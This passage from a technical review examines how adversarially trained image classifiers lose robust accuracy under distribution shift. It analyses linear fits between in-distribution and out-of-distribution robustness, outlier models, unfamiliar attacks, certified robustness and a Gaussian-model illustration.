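where β is now the line for robust accuracy. For the WideResNet it is −0.9 points. Li and colleagues compared several dozen models this way when they looked at the effects of training data, architecture, size and training method, and under dataset shift the values ran from −1.9 to +1.5 points. Differences in ID robust accuracy between models are often ten times as large.

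On CIFAR-10, ID clean accuracy cannot replace ID robust accuracy as a predictor of OOD robust accuracy. It explains only 12% of the variation among the ℓ∞ models and 4% among the ℓ2 models, compared with 75% on ImageNet. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to their own CIFAR-10 models, many of which have high clean accuracy but poor robustness. The ImageNet models mostly come from published work, where models with higher clean accuracy tend to be more robust too. If a collection includes only good models, clean accuracy might therefore look more predictive than it is.

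### How large is the discount?

Under dataset shift, robust accuracy drops by an average of 18 points for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, 20 points for the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models and 27 points for the ImageNet models. (The paper's introduction gives 18, 31 and 24 points, but those figures appear to average in the losses under unfamiliar attacks.)

The average drop depends on which models are in the collection. For CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞, the mean of the two fitted lines has a slope of 0.715 and an intercept of −5.23, so a model with ID robust accuracy x loses about

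0.285x + 5.23

points. An 18-point loss corresponds to an ID robust accuracy of about 45%, which is a long way below the current leaders. Anyone who takes a leading model's score from a leaderboard and subtracts 18 will be too optimistic. The WideResNet-70-16 loses 26.3 points, and the best ImageNet model in the study, a large Swin transformer, falls from 59.8% to 23.6%, a loss of 36.2.

The discount also depends heavily on the shift. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, the average drop is 8 points under shot noise, 9 under Gaussian noise and 12 under impulse noise, but 30 under fog, 32 under reduced contrast and 38 on the restyled images in CIFAR10-R. A single discount therefore fits few of the conditions a deployed model would meet.

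The spread is even wider on ImageNet. The fitted line for JPEG compression has a slope of 0.81 and an intercept close to zero, so the Swin transformer, the study's best ImageNet model, should keep about 48% robust accuracy on compressed images. The line for fog has a slope of 0.12 and an intercept of −3.55, so the same model should keep only about 4%. Ten more points of ID robust accuracy would add roughly eight points under JPEG compression and only slightly more than one under fog.

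The average loss also depends on how the shifts are weighted. For a CIFAR-10 model with 45% ID robust accuracy, the two lines imply a loss of 22.5 points on natural shifts and 13.6 on corruptions. Li and colleagues weight the two groups equally, which gives the 18-point loss. If each of the 19 shifts counted equally, the 15 corruptions would dominate the average and the loss would be between 15 and 16 points. Neither choice is wrong, since nobody knows how often each kind of shift occurs in practice.

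### Do stronger models lose more?

Li and colleagues conclude that the more robust a model is on familiar images, the more robustness it loses under shift. They report losses of 30 and 18 points for the top and bottom models in their CIFAR-10 table. The 30-point loss matches a column that also includes unfamiliar attacks. Under dataset shift alone, the losses are 26.3 and 18.0 points, so the conclusion still holds.

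It holds in percentage points, but the result is different for the share of its robust accuracy that each model keeps. The table below compares the first and last models in each of the paper's three leaderboards. The leaderboards list selected published models, so the last model isn't necessarily the worst in the whole collection (the PreActResNet-18 ranks 111th for ID robust accuracy).

| Models | Position | ID robust accuracy | OOD robust accuracy | Points lost | Share kept |
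|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | First | 70.7% | 44.4% | 26.3 | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Last | 43.3% | 25.3% | 18.0 | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | First | 85.0% | 60.8% | 24.1 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Last | 66.1% | 43.8% | 22.3 | 66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | First | 59.8% | 23.6% | 36.2 | 39% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Last | 45.8% | 14.7% | 31.0 | 32% |

In all three set-ups the stronger model loses more points but keeps a larger share. This is no paradox, because any line with a slope below one and a negative intercept has both properties. Write the line as ax + b, where x is ID robust accuracy. Then

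points lost = (1 − a)x − b

share kept = a + b/x

The first expression grows with x because a is below one. The second also grows with x because b is negative, and subtracting a fixed amount removes a smaller fraction of a larger score. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, the fitted values predict a share of 59% for the last model and 64% for the first, close to the measured 58% and 63%.

The stronger model looks worse again if we compare error rates instead of accuracy. Under attack, the WideResNet-70-16 misclassifies 29.3% of familiar images and 55.6% of shifted ones, so its error rate nearly doubles. The PreActResNet-18's error rate rises from 56.7% to 74.7%, an increase of about a third. A strong model has more accuracy to lose, and whether it seems more fragile depends on whether we compare absolute or relative changes, and on whether the relative changes are in accuracy or error.

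On CIFAR-10, each extra point of ID robust accuracy brings about 0.7 points OOD, whether the model starts at 40% or at 65%. On ImageNet, the gain is only about half a point. Li and colleagues also describe this pattern as diminishing returns from progress on ID robustness, but a straight line has constant returns, and these fits show no sign that the gain shrinks as ID robustness rises.

These ratios matter little for choosing between models. The WideResNet is 27.4 points ahead of the PreActResNet on in-distribution (ID) images and 19.1 points ahead on shifted ones. A leaderboard of ID robust accuracy is therefore a sound way to tell good models from mediocre ones for use on shifted data.

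Robust accuracy on familiar images is much less useful for separating models near the top. The five CIFAR-10 models ranked third to seventh on familiar images have between 66.0% and 67.7% robust accuracy. On shifted images, all five fall between 42.3% and 42.7%, and the two that led the group on familiar images come last. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 have only about 2,000 images each, so differences this small on shifted images could easily be chance. A lead of a point or two on a leaderboard is therefore very little help in predicting which model will do better once the images change.

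### Adversarial training also tidies the clean line

Li and colleagues used the same collection to plot clean accuracy on shifted images for models trained to resist attack. For ordinary models, noise had been one of the main cases where the line failed. Miller and colleagues found no linear trend in clean accuracy for several of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. Under Gaussian noise and shot noise, Li and colleagues found an R² near 0 for ordinary models but around 0.8 for adversarially trained models. ID clean accuracy therefore predicts adversarially trained models' clean accuracy on noisy images reasonably well.

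Their explanation starts from the fact that adversarial training tends to improve clean accuracy on corrupted images. Noise sharply reduces the accuracy of ordinary models, and the size of the drop varies widely, even between models that are equally accurate on familiar images. Adversarial training limits the drop, so accuracy can vary less between models.

The linear classifier in Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model suggests why this might happen with noise in particular. If the classifier's score is θᵀx, adding independent noise of standard deviation s to every input value gives the score a random error with standard deviation s‖θ‖. An ℓ2 attacker with budget ε can lower the score of a correct answer by ε‖θ‖. Both effects are proportional to ‖θ‖, so training against the attacker also discourages weights that make the classifier sensitive to noise. However, deep networks are not linear,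 and Li and colleagues did not test this mechanism.

They acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. They measured the fit for adversarially trained models on untransformed percentages, but the figures for ordinary models come from Miller and colleagues, who used a transformed scale. The mismatch probably doesn't create the effect, since the transformation generally makes the points fall closer to a straight line and so should have favoured the ordinary models.

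The starting value is a bigger source of uncertainty. Li and colleagues' comparison starts from an R² near zero for ordinary models, but Miller and colleagues' own experiment with Gaussian noise gave 0.44. The improvement to around 0.8 is considerable from either starting point, though it may be only about half as large as Li and colleagues' comparison suggests.

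## Where does the linear pattern weaken or fail?

The near-perfect fits for robust accuracy come from averaging over many shifts. On some individual shifts, models follow the line much less closely, and a few fall far below it. Li and colleagues identify noise, fog, reduced contrast, CIFAR10-R and ImageNet-A as the shifts with relatively weak correlations.

These shifts can still show a strong linear fit in some set-ups. For example, fog has an R² of 0.97 among CIFAR-10 models built to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Fog is presumably on the list because the fit is worse in other set-ups, and because even on CIFAR-10 it gets worse when the weaker models are removed.

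### A loose fit and a large drop are different problems

For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, the table shows the average loss of robust accuracy and how closely the line fits. The last column gives the fit for the same models' clean accuracy.

| Shift | Average drop in robust accuracy (points) | R², robust accuracy | R², clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 8 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 9 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
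| Impulse noise | 12 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Fog | 30 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Reduced contrast | 32 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR10-R (restyled images) | 38 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The drop measures how much robust accuracy the models lose on average, while R² depends on how much they scatter around the fitted line. If every model lost exactly 38 points, R² would be 1. CIFAR10-R comes fairly close to this, so robust accuracy there is low but predictable. Under impulse noise, most models do well, but robust accuracy on familiar images predicts less reliably which ones will.

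R² also depends on the slope of the line and on how much the models differ to begin with. If a is the slope, v the variance of ID robust accuracy between models, and s² the variance of the scatter around the line, then

R² = a²v / (a²v + s²)

A shallow slope can make R² low even when models stay close to the line. Suppose ID robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points. With a slope of 0.8 and a typical scatter of 3 points, R² is 0.88. The fitted line for fog on ImageNet has a slope of 0.12, and at that slope a scatter of 1 point lowers R² to 0.59. The line would still predict each model's robust accuracy in fog to within a point or so, because all the models do about equally badly. ImageNet-A may have a low R² for a similar reason. Its photographs were chosen because they are hard to classify, so robust accuracy on them is probably too low to vary much between models.

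### Models that collapse under noise

The most extreme failure in the collection is also under noise. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a WideResNet-28-10 with HAT (helper-based adversarial training), which adds deliberately mislabelled examples to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. The network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 61.0%, but it falls 46 points to about 15% under Gaussian noise, while the average model loses 9 points. It falls 43 points under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise.

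This barely shows in the overall score. For a model with 61.0% ID robust accuracy, the lines for natural shifts and corruptions together predict 38.4% on shifted images, and the network scores 35.1%. It loses 37, 31 and 30 points more than the average model on the three kinds of noise. Each kind counts for only a thirtieth of the overall score, so these extra losses lower it by about 3.3 points, which accounts for the whole gap.

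Testing the HAT network on noisy images without an attacker would probably have missed most of the problem too. Its clean accuracy averages 69.5% over all the shifts, compared with 69.8% for another network in the collection that has almost the same clean accuracy on familiar images. If noise had also lowered the HAT network's clean accuracy by an extra 30 points, the gap between these averages would be about three points.

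Nobody has established the cause. RobustBench has three other models trained with HAT, and none of them collapses. One is a smaller network that also used extra synthetic data, so neither the method nor the synthetic data is enough to cause the collapse. Li and colleagues suspect something specific to this implementation or training run.

Milder losses of the same kind are more systematic. They occur in models trained with AutoAugment, which edits the training images using combinations chosen by an automated search, and with IDBH, an augmentation scheme designed for adversarial training. They don't occur with the other augmentations tested, such as Cutout, which blanks out part of each image. Li and colleagues suggest that AutoAugment and IDBH may share an image operation that the others lack, but have not tested this. A training recipe for vision transformers by Debenedetti and colleagues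 also leads to unusual losses under Gaussian and shot noise. The recipe combines many techniques, so finding the cause would mean removing them one at a time.

Averaging over severity levels can also hide failures. The benchmark's score for each corruption is a mean over five levels, and a model can do well at one level and badly at the next. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean and very slightly noisy handwritten digits, then tested them on ten levels of noise. Among the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 networks, those that did best at the fourth level scored 97.4% there, 84.0% at the fifth level and 54.8% at the sixth. This experiment involved no attacker, but robust accuracy could fall just as suddenly.

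### The choice of models changes the fit

Li and colleagues refitted the CIFAR-10 lines several times, each time excluding more of the weak models by raising the minimum sum of clean and robust accuracy. R² fell considerably under CIFAR10-R, noise, fog, glass blur, frost and contrast. They conclude that the weak correlations come mainly from the high-performing public models, whose training methods vary more than those of the models they trained themselves.

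That is plausible, but R² would fall even if the good models were no more erratic than the weak ones. Removing weak models narrows the range of ID robust accuracy, so v in the formula above gets smaller while the scatter stays the same. If the standard deviation of ID robust accuracy halves, an R² of 0.99 falls only to 0.96, but an R² of 0.86 falls to 0.61, so the gap between well-fitting and poorly fitting shifts widens. Comparing the scatter in percentage points before and after the removal would distinguish the two explanations.

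There is more direct evidence for noise, because every catastrophic loss that Li and colleagues observed was in a public model. R² is calculated from squared errors, so a model 37 points below the line counts as much as 1,369 models that each miss by one point. Only about a quarter of the 396 ℓ∞ models are public, so an outlier also counts roughly four times as much when the fit uses only those.

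The laboratory's own 300 or so ℓ∞ models also amount to much less independent evidence than their number suggests, because the 15 variants of each architecture are likely to miss the line in the same direction. If the correlation between misses within an architecture were 0.5, the 300 models would carry about as much information as

300 / (1 + 14 × 0.5) ≈ 38

independent ones. The 0.5 is only an illustration. Even this calculation assumes that the architectures are independent of one another, although all 20 of them share the same few training methods. If one of those methods had an unusual effect under fog, adding more architectures would not make the collection any more representative of other methods. The ℓ2 collection is even more one-sided, with about 220 of its 239 models from the one laboratory.

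The ImageNet collection has only 56 models, all from published work. Even if they were independent, an R² of 0.90 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.83 to 0.94. But they aren't independent, since two research projects supplied 17 of the 20 models at the top of the ImageNet table. The ImageNet lines therefore describe a small group of related training recipes, and their slopes are less certain than those for CIFAR-10.

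The laboratory's weaker models also explain much of the poor match between ID clean accuracy and OOD robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but published networks can show it too. Two of them have nearly the same ID clean accuracy, 84.4% and 84.5%, but their ID robust accuracy is 41.9% and 53.7%. Their OOD robust accuracy is 24.7% and 33.0%. The line for robust accuracy predicts both values almost exactly, while clean accuracy can't distinguish the two networks. Among the laboratory's own models, some of the TRADES settings may have made the mismatch worse because they gave little weight to stability under attack.

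### Unfamiliar attacks

The correlation is weakest under threat shift, when the images stay the same and the attack changes. Li and colleagues ran six unfamiliar attacks, two of which use standard norms but differ from the training attack in either budget or norm. For example, CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 are tested against an ℓ∞ attack of 12/255 and an ℓ2 attack of 0.5.

The other four attacks don't limit the change with these norms:

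- StAdv shifts pixels slightly, so that the image warps.
- ReColor changes the colours across the whole image.
- PPGD and LPA may change pixels freely as long as the result stays close to the original on LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity computed with a neural network.

Robustness to the training attack predicts robustness to larger budgets and other norms well, with an R² above 0.7 in every set-up. The fit is closer when the budget changes than when the norm changes. This is expected, because a model that classifies an image correctly under every perturbation within 12/255 also does so under every perturbation within 8/255.

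On CIFAR-10, robustness to StAdv or LPA has an R² close to zero with ℓ∞ robustness. For StAdv, this may be because moving a sharp edge by one pixel can turn a dark pixel light. That change is many times larger than 8/255, so training against small changes in colour values covers very few of the changes the attack can make. Robustness to ReColor, an exception among these four attacks, correlates well with ℓ∞ robustness.

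For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, a linear fit predicting average robustness to the four attacks from ℓ∞ robustness has an R² of 0.62. Its slope is 0.37, so ten more points of ℓ∞ robustness correspond to less than four points on that average. Even this gain is misleading for StAdv and LPA, because ranking models by ℓ∞ robustness barely helps in choosing one that withstands either attack. Some training methods, however, do much better against such attacks than their ℓ∞ robustness would suggest.

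The size of the loss does not indicate this difference. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, robust accuracy drops by an average of 18 points under unfamiliar attacks, the same as under dataset shift. The average drop under unfamiliar attacks is 22 points for ImageNet, less than under dataset shift, and 42 points for the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models.

In the ℓ2 collection, pooling two groups of models also makes some of these correlations look weaker than they are. The laboratory's own models and the public ones follow separate lines, most visibly under PPGD, so a single line fits neither group well. Removing either group improves the fit for most attacks, whereas removing the weak models under dataset shift worsened several fits.

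### Training on several domains

The models in the large survey were mostly trained on a single source of images. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) instead trained networks on several domains at once and tested them on one left out of training (*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*). In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, so a network might be trained on three and attacked on the fourth. All the networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet.

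The networks below learned from an equal mix of clean and PGD-perturbed images. The attack is AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Robust accuracy, training domains | Robust accuracy, unseen domain | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Artistic style | 76.0% | 56.7% | 19.3 |
| OfficeHome | Style of picture | 52.3% | 34.0% | 18.3 |
| VLCS | Source collection | 58.8% | 47.1% | 11.6 |
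| TerraIncognita | Location of wildlife camera | 52.9% | 4.0% | 48.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 83.3% | 61.0% | 22.3 |

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude from this that robustness generalises to unseen domains. They compare the adversarially trained network's 56.7% robust accuracy on the unseen PACS domain with 0.3% for a network without adversarial training, a large gain that clearly carries over to new images. Li and colleagues instead compare each model's OOD result with its own ID result. By that standard, the adversarially trained PACS network has lost 19 points, much like the average CIFAR-10 model in their survey. The two papers describe similar results, and "generalises" here means only that a good part of the robustness survives.

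On TerraIncognita, hardly any provable robustness carries over. The training-domain score doesn't predict this, since it is within a point of the training-domain score on OfficeHome, where the network keeps 34.0%. A line fitted to one shift can't be applied to another. Visual similarity doesn't predict which shifts will be harmless either. Photographs were the PACS domain furthest from the others as measured by FID, which compares the statistics of a neural network's internal features on two sets of images, yet provable robustness carried over to them best.

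Alhamoud and colleagues say that more robustness on the training domains consistently brings more on the unseen domain. At a budget of 2/255, TRADES beats PGD training on both measures for all five datasets. At 4/255, OfficeHome is an exception, with PGD training ahead on the training domains (41.8% to 39.0%) but behind on the unseen one (25.2% to 26.4%). The TRADES results vary by several points between runs, so this reversal may well be due to chance. The study compares only two robust training methods on each dataset, and two points always lie on a straight line, so it supports the general direction of the trend but can't test whether the trend is linear.

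Under the hospital shift, clean accuracy falls by only four points, from 95.3% to 91.4%, while robust accuracy falls by 22 points. A hospital that checked only clean accuracy on its own slides would miss the larger drop.

### Certified robustness under corruption

All the robust accuracies so far are upper bounds. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, avoided this by measuring proven robustness. They used randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of the copies would get the winning label, no ℓ2 change smaller than

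σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. With σ = 0.25, a share of 99% guarantees a radius of 0.58, and a share of 90% guarantees only 0.32. (The guarantee holds with very high probability, because p comes from a sample of 100,000 noisy copies.) A corruption can therefore weaken the guarantee without changing the label, simply by making the vote less one-sided.

The researchers averaged this radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero. The standard smoothed CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.461 on familiar images and 0.363 over the 15 corruptions. Its average fell only slightly under Gaussian noise, to 0.448, but dropped to 0.187 in fog and 0.137 under reduced contrast. On ImageNet, the average fell by more than half, from 0.600 to 0.256.

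The order matches the large survey, where noise caused small drops and fog and contrast caused large ones. The small loss under noise is expected because these networks were trained on images with added Gaussian noise. Sun and colleagues found that smoothed networks generally perform well under fine-grained changes such as noise and poorly under changes spread over large areas of the image, such as fog.

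They argue that foggy and low-contrast images aren't simply too hard, because other leading networks still score well on them. But that comparison includes networks from RobustBench's corruption leaderboard that have almost no resistance to attack, so it must be about accuracy without an attacker. It shows that the images are still recognisable, but not that ordinary adversarial training would protect against attacks on them. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models in the large survey lose about 30 points of robust accuracy in fog.

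A network's certified radius on familiar images doesn't determine its radius on corrupted ones either. Two of the study's CIFAR-10 training methods have the same radius on familiar images, 0.535, but average 0.439 and 0.460 under corruption. The better one adds training images with random changes at both coarse and fine scales. Adding AutoAugment to the standard method lowers the radius on familiar images from 0.461 to 0.411 but slightly raises the average under corruption, from 0.363 to 0.372. These are only a few methods, but they show that rankings can change under corruption when the differences between models are small.

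Neither of these studies replicates the survey of 706 models, since each compares only a handful of training methods. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested adversarially trained networks on five medical datasets. Without an attack, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted retinal scans from 27.7% to 60.9%. The researchers ran AutoAttack only on the uncorrupted images, so their results can't show whether robust accuracy stays on the line.

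## Why does robust accuracy fall further than clean accuracy?

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly under every permitted perturbation, and one permitted choice is to leave the image alone. So every image that survives the attack is also one that the model gets right without an attack, and

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × survival share

The survival share is the fraction of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack. If correct classifications were as hard to attack after a distribution shift as before it, this share would stay the same.

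The share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack also falls under distribution shift. For the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, it drops from 76% on familiar images to 58% on shifted ones. For the large Swin transformer, the best ImageNet model that Li and colleagues tested, it drops from 76% to 51%, as clean accuracy falls from 78.9% to 45.8% and robust accuracy from 59.8% to 23.6%.

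The CIFAR-10 WideResNet keeps 82% of its clean accuracy and 77% of its survival share, so it keeps 63% of its robust accuracy (0.82 × 0.77). The ImageNet Swin transformer keeps 58% and 68%, so it keeps 39% of its robust accuracy. The drop in clean accuracy therefore contributes less than the drop in survival share to the WideResNet's loss of robust accuracy, but more to the Swin's.

Robust accuracy falls further than clean accuracy as a proportion of its starting value, but not always in percentage points. The WideResNet loses 26.3 points of robust accuracy and 17.2 of clean accuracy, while the weaker PreActResNet-18 loses about 18 points of each. Because the PreActResNet-18 starts with much less robust accuracy than clean accuracy, it keeps 78% of its clean accuracy but only 58% of its robust accuracy.

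### Adding an attacker to the Gaussian model

Miller and colleagues used a Gaussian model to explain why clean accuracy stays on the line. Their model has no attacker, but adding one takes only a few lines of algebra. The extension is this report's own illustration, not a published result.

As before, the class centres are μ and −μ, the noise has standard deviation σ, and θ holds the linear classifier's weights. Define an image's margin as its distance from the classifier's decision boundary, with a minus sign if the image is on the wrong side. Margins follow a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ/‖θ‖ and standard deviation σ. Clean accuracy is the chance that a margin is above zero, so its probit is

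m = θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ)

An ℓ2 attacker does best by pushing the image straight at the boundary, and succeeds whenever the margin is smaller than the budget ε. Robust accuracy is the chance that a margin is above ε, and its probit is

r = m − e, where e = ε/σ

So the attack costs e probit units. Now let a shift multiply the distance between the classes by α and the noise by γ. (The original model also moves the centres in a random direction, which has little effect in high dimensions.) The attacker's budget stays at ε. On the shifted data,

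clean probit = αm/γ

robust probit = (αm − e)/γ

Replacing m with r + e turns the second formula into a line that relates OOD to ID robust accuracy:

OOD robust probit = (α/γ) · r − (1 − α)e/γ

Both lines have slope α/γ, and the clean line passes through the origin. When the shift brings the classes closer together (α < 1), the robust line is lower than the clean line by (1 − α)e/γ, because margins are thinner on average but the attacker can still move each image as far as before.

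### Checking the illustration against measured models

In the simplest case, γ = 1, the shift does not change the noise. The attack then lowers probit accuracy by the same amount on OOD images as on ID images, so any three of a model's four accuracies predict the fourth. For the WideResNet-70-16, the attack lowers the probit of ID accuracy from 1.491 to 0.545, a reduction of 0.946. Subtracting 0.946 from the probit of OOD clean accuracy, 0.706, gives −0.240. This corresponds to a predicted OOD robust accuracy of 40.5%, compared with the measured 44.4%.

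The table applies this rule to the first and last CIFAR-10 models in Li and colleagues' published tables and to the Swin transformer. For comparison, it gives the robust accuracy each model would have if its survival share stayed constant.

| Model | Survival share, ID | Survival share, OOD | OOD robust accuracy if the share were constant | OOD robust accuracy if the probit cost were constant | Measured |
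|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, WideResNet-70-16 | 76% | 58% | 57.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, PreActResNet-18 | 52% | 39% | 33.7% | 22.6% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2, WideResNet-70-16 | 89% | 76% | 71.2% | 57.1% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2, WideResNet-28-4 | 75% | 61% | 54.3% | 43.3% | 43.8% |
| ImageNet ℓ∞, Swin-L | 76% | 51% | 34.7% | 25.5% | 23.6% |

A constant survival share gives figures 8 to 13 points too high. A constant probit cost comes within four points for all five models, although nothing in the rule was fitted to OOD robust accuracy. (The derivation assumes an ℓ2 attack. An ℓ∞ attack costs different linear classifiers different amounts, but for any one classifier the cost is still the same on both kinds of image when γ = 1.)

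The survival share falls under this rule because margins follow a bell curve. When clean accuracy is 93%, most margins are well above zero and few images lie just on the correct side of the boundary. At 76%, the peak of the curve is much closer to the boundary, so many more correct answers have a margin smaller than ε. An attack that lowers accuracy by 0.946 probit units therefore removes 22.5 percentage points in the first case and 35.5 in the second, even if the attacker is no stronger and the network no less stable.

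### Noise and low contrast

The formulas also suggest why robust accuracy falls much more on some corruptions than on others. If the WideResNet behaved exactly like the linear classifier, noise that raised the spread by a quarter (α = 1, γ = 1.25) would lower its clean accuracy from 93.2% to 88.4% and its robust accuracy from 70.7% to 66.8%. The losses are small and similar because the noise doesn't change the distance between the classes.

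Halving the contrast halves both the signal and the noise in the image, so α and γ are both 0.5. The signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change, and clean accuracy stays at 93.2%. But every margin is also halved, so the attack lowers accuracy by twice as many probit units, and robust accuracy falls to 34.4%.

The order matches the survey, where the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models lost an average of 9 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise and 32 under reduced contrast. The match is only rough because real networks also misclassify many unattacked low-contrast images.

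### Where the illustration breaks down

With two classes, an accuracy below 50% is worse than guessing, and the formulas produce it only if the shift swaps the classes (a negative α). The Swin transformer's 45.8% clean accuracy on shifted images is far better than guessing among 1,000 classes, so its row in the table tests only the rule of constant cost, not the rest of the model.

The OOD figures are also averages over many shifts, and averaging accuracies before converting them to probits gives a different result from averaging the probits. If half of the shifts left the WideResNet with 90% clean accuracy and half with 62%, its average would be 76%. Subtracting 0.946 probit units from each gives robust accuracies of 63.1% and 26.1%, which average 44.6%, rather than the 40.5% predicted from the average clean accuracy. The split is invented, so the closeness to the measured 44.4% is luck,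 but applying the rule to an average always gives too low a figure when some shifts are harder than others. That could explain why all four CIFAR-10 models do better than predicted. It can't explain why the Swin transformer does worse, so the attack must lower that model's accuracy by more probit units on shifted images than on familiar ones.

A more serious problem is that e is the same for every linear classifier facing an ℓ2 attack in this model. Any two classifiers with equal clean accuracy would then have equal robust accuracy, and adversarial training would achieve nothing. But on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is a very poor guide to robust accuracy. Letting e vary between classifiers solves this, but it also scatters them around the line, because the offset (1 − α)e/γ then varies too. At the same ID robust accuracy, a model with higher clean accuracy loses more accuracy to the attack and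 should do worse under attack on shifted images.

The published models show some sign of this. Two WideResNets have nearly the same ID robust accuracy (64.7% and 64.8%) but different ID clean accuracies (93.6% and 88.5%). The constant-cost rule predicts OOD robust accuracies of 34.5% for the first and 39.0% for the second. The measured values are 39.6% and 41.4%, so the difference is in the predicted direction but less than half the predicted size. The illustration accounts fairly well for how low robust accuracy is on shifted images, but not for how closely the models follow a line.

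The prediction of equal slopes is hard to test with the published fits. Li and colleagues report a much lower slope for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy, but they fitted percentages, not probits. Going from the PreActResNet-18 to the WideResNet-70-16, each extra ID point comes with 1.12 OOD points for clean accuracy and 0.70 for robust accuracy. On the probit scale, the ratios are 0.62 for clean and 0.73 for robust. Two models are too few to settle the question, but the choice of scale may explain much of why the reported robust slope is lower.

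### Some images are harder to defend

Thin margins could come from the images as well as from the network. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed images in ways that preserve their meaning, then trained new networks on each changed version and tested them on the same version. The test images are therefore in-distribution for each network, so any loss of robustness comes from the images themselves.

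In theory, if a transformation of the images can be undone, it can't change the best possible clean accuracy, because a classifier could undo it and proceed as before. The best possible robust accuracy can still fall, because the transformation may bring images of different classes closer together.

Their example uses images whose d pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one version, the label depends on whether the first pixel is above one half. A perfect classifier then has a robust error of 2ε, because only images with a first pixel within ε of one half are vulnerable. A reversible rearrangement makes the label depend on whether the sum of all the pixels is above d/2. The clean error is still zero, but an attacker can now nudge every pixel in the same direction, and the robust error is at least

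1 − 1/(4dε²)

With CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values and a budget of 8/255, the robust error is 6.3% in the first version and at least 92% in the second.

Ding and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 images with an operation called saturation. Level 2 leaves an image unchanged. Higher levels push colour values towards 0 or 1, so a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91 at level 16. Level 1 moves values towards mid-grey, so 0.6 becomes 0.52. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they blurred the edges of the strokes. The attack budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

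| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Survival share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, level 1 (greyer) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 99% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% | 96% |
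| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% | 85% |

Across the CIFAR-10 versions in the table, the clean accuracy of ordinary networks varies by about two points, while the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varies by 46. Ding and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they brightened or darkened the images, as a change in camera exposure would. Robust accuracy can even be higher on images that are harder to classify. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, ordinary training reached 92.7% clean accuracy and adversarial training reached 65.3% robust accuracy. Reducing the pictures to their outlines lowered clean accuracy to 88.3% and raised robust accuracy to 86.6%.

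Wider margins are the obvious explanation for the gains from saturation. To test this, the researchers measured the distance between each class and its nearest neighbours in other classes. Datasets with larger distances tended to allow more robustness, but robust accuracy still varied across three versions of MNIST that the researchers built with the same distance, 6.85. It was 89.6% on smoothed digits, 94.9% on original digits with slightly reduced contrast, and 98.5% on black-and-white digits whose contrast was reduced further. The average distance between classes is evidently too crude a measure of how much room a classifier has between them.

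Ding and colleagues ruled out the limit on pixel values as the explanation for saturation's effect on robust accuracy. A saturated pixel is already near 0 or 1, so an attacker who must stay in that range can move it in only one direction. Removing this limit lowered robust accuracy on fully saturated CIFAR-10 images only from 79.7% to 79.4%.

These results make the discount in the large survey harder to interpret. Li and colleagues tested fixed networks on new images, so robust accuracy could have fallen because the networks had not learned to resist attacks on such images, because the images are harder for any network to classify correctly under attack, or both. Adversarially training a network on foggy images and then attacking it on foggy images would estimate the second effect. If that network also did badly, better generalisation from clear images could recover little of the loss.

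### What the theoretical bounds allow

Another line of theory asks how bad robust accuracy on new data can get. Yang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *TAROT*, a paper that also proposes a training method, prove an upper limit on the error rate under attack in a target domain (here, the OOD data) for a model with labelled images only from a source domain (the ID data). With high probability,

OOD robust error ≤ R + D + λ + K + 2εL/ρ

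- R is the model's error on the ID images without an attack, with a partial penalty for correct answers whose score leads by less than a chosen amount ρ.
- D is the robust discrepancy. It compares the model with a rival classifier, and measures how much more they disagree on attacked OOD images than on unattacked ID images. The rival is whichever one makes this difference largest.
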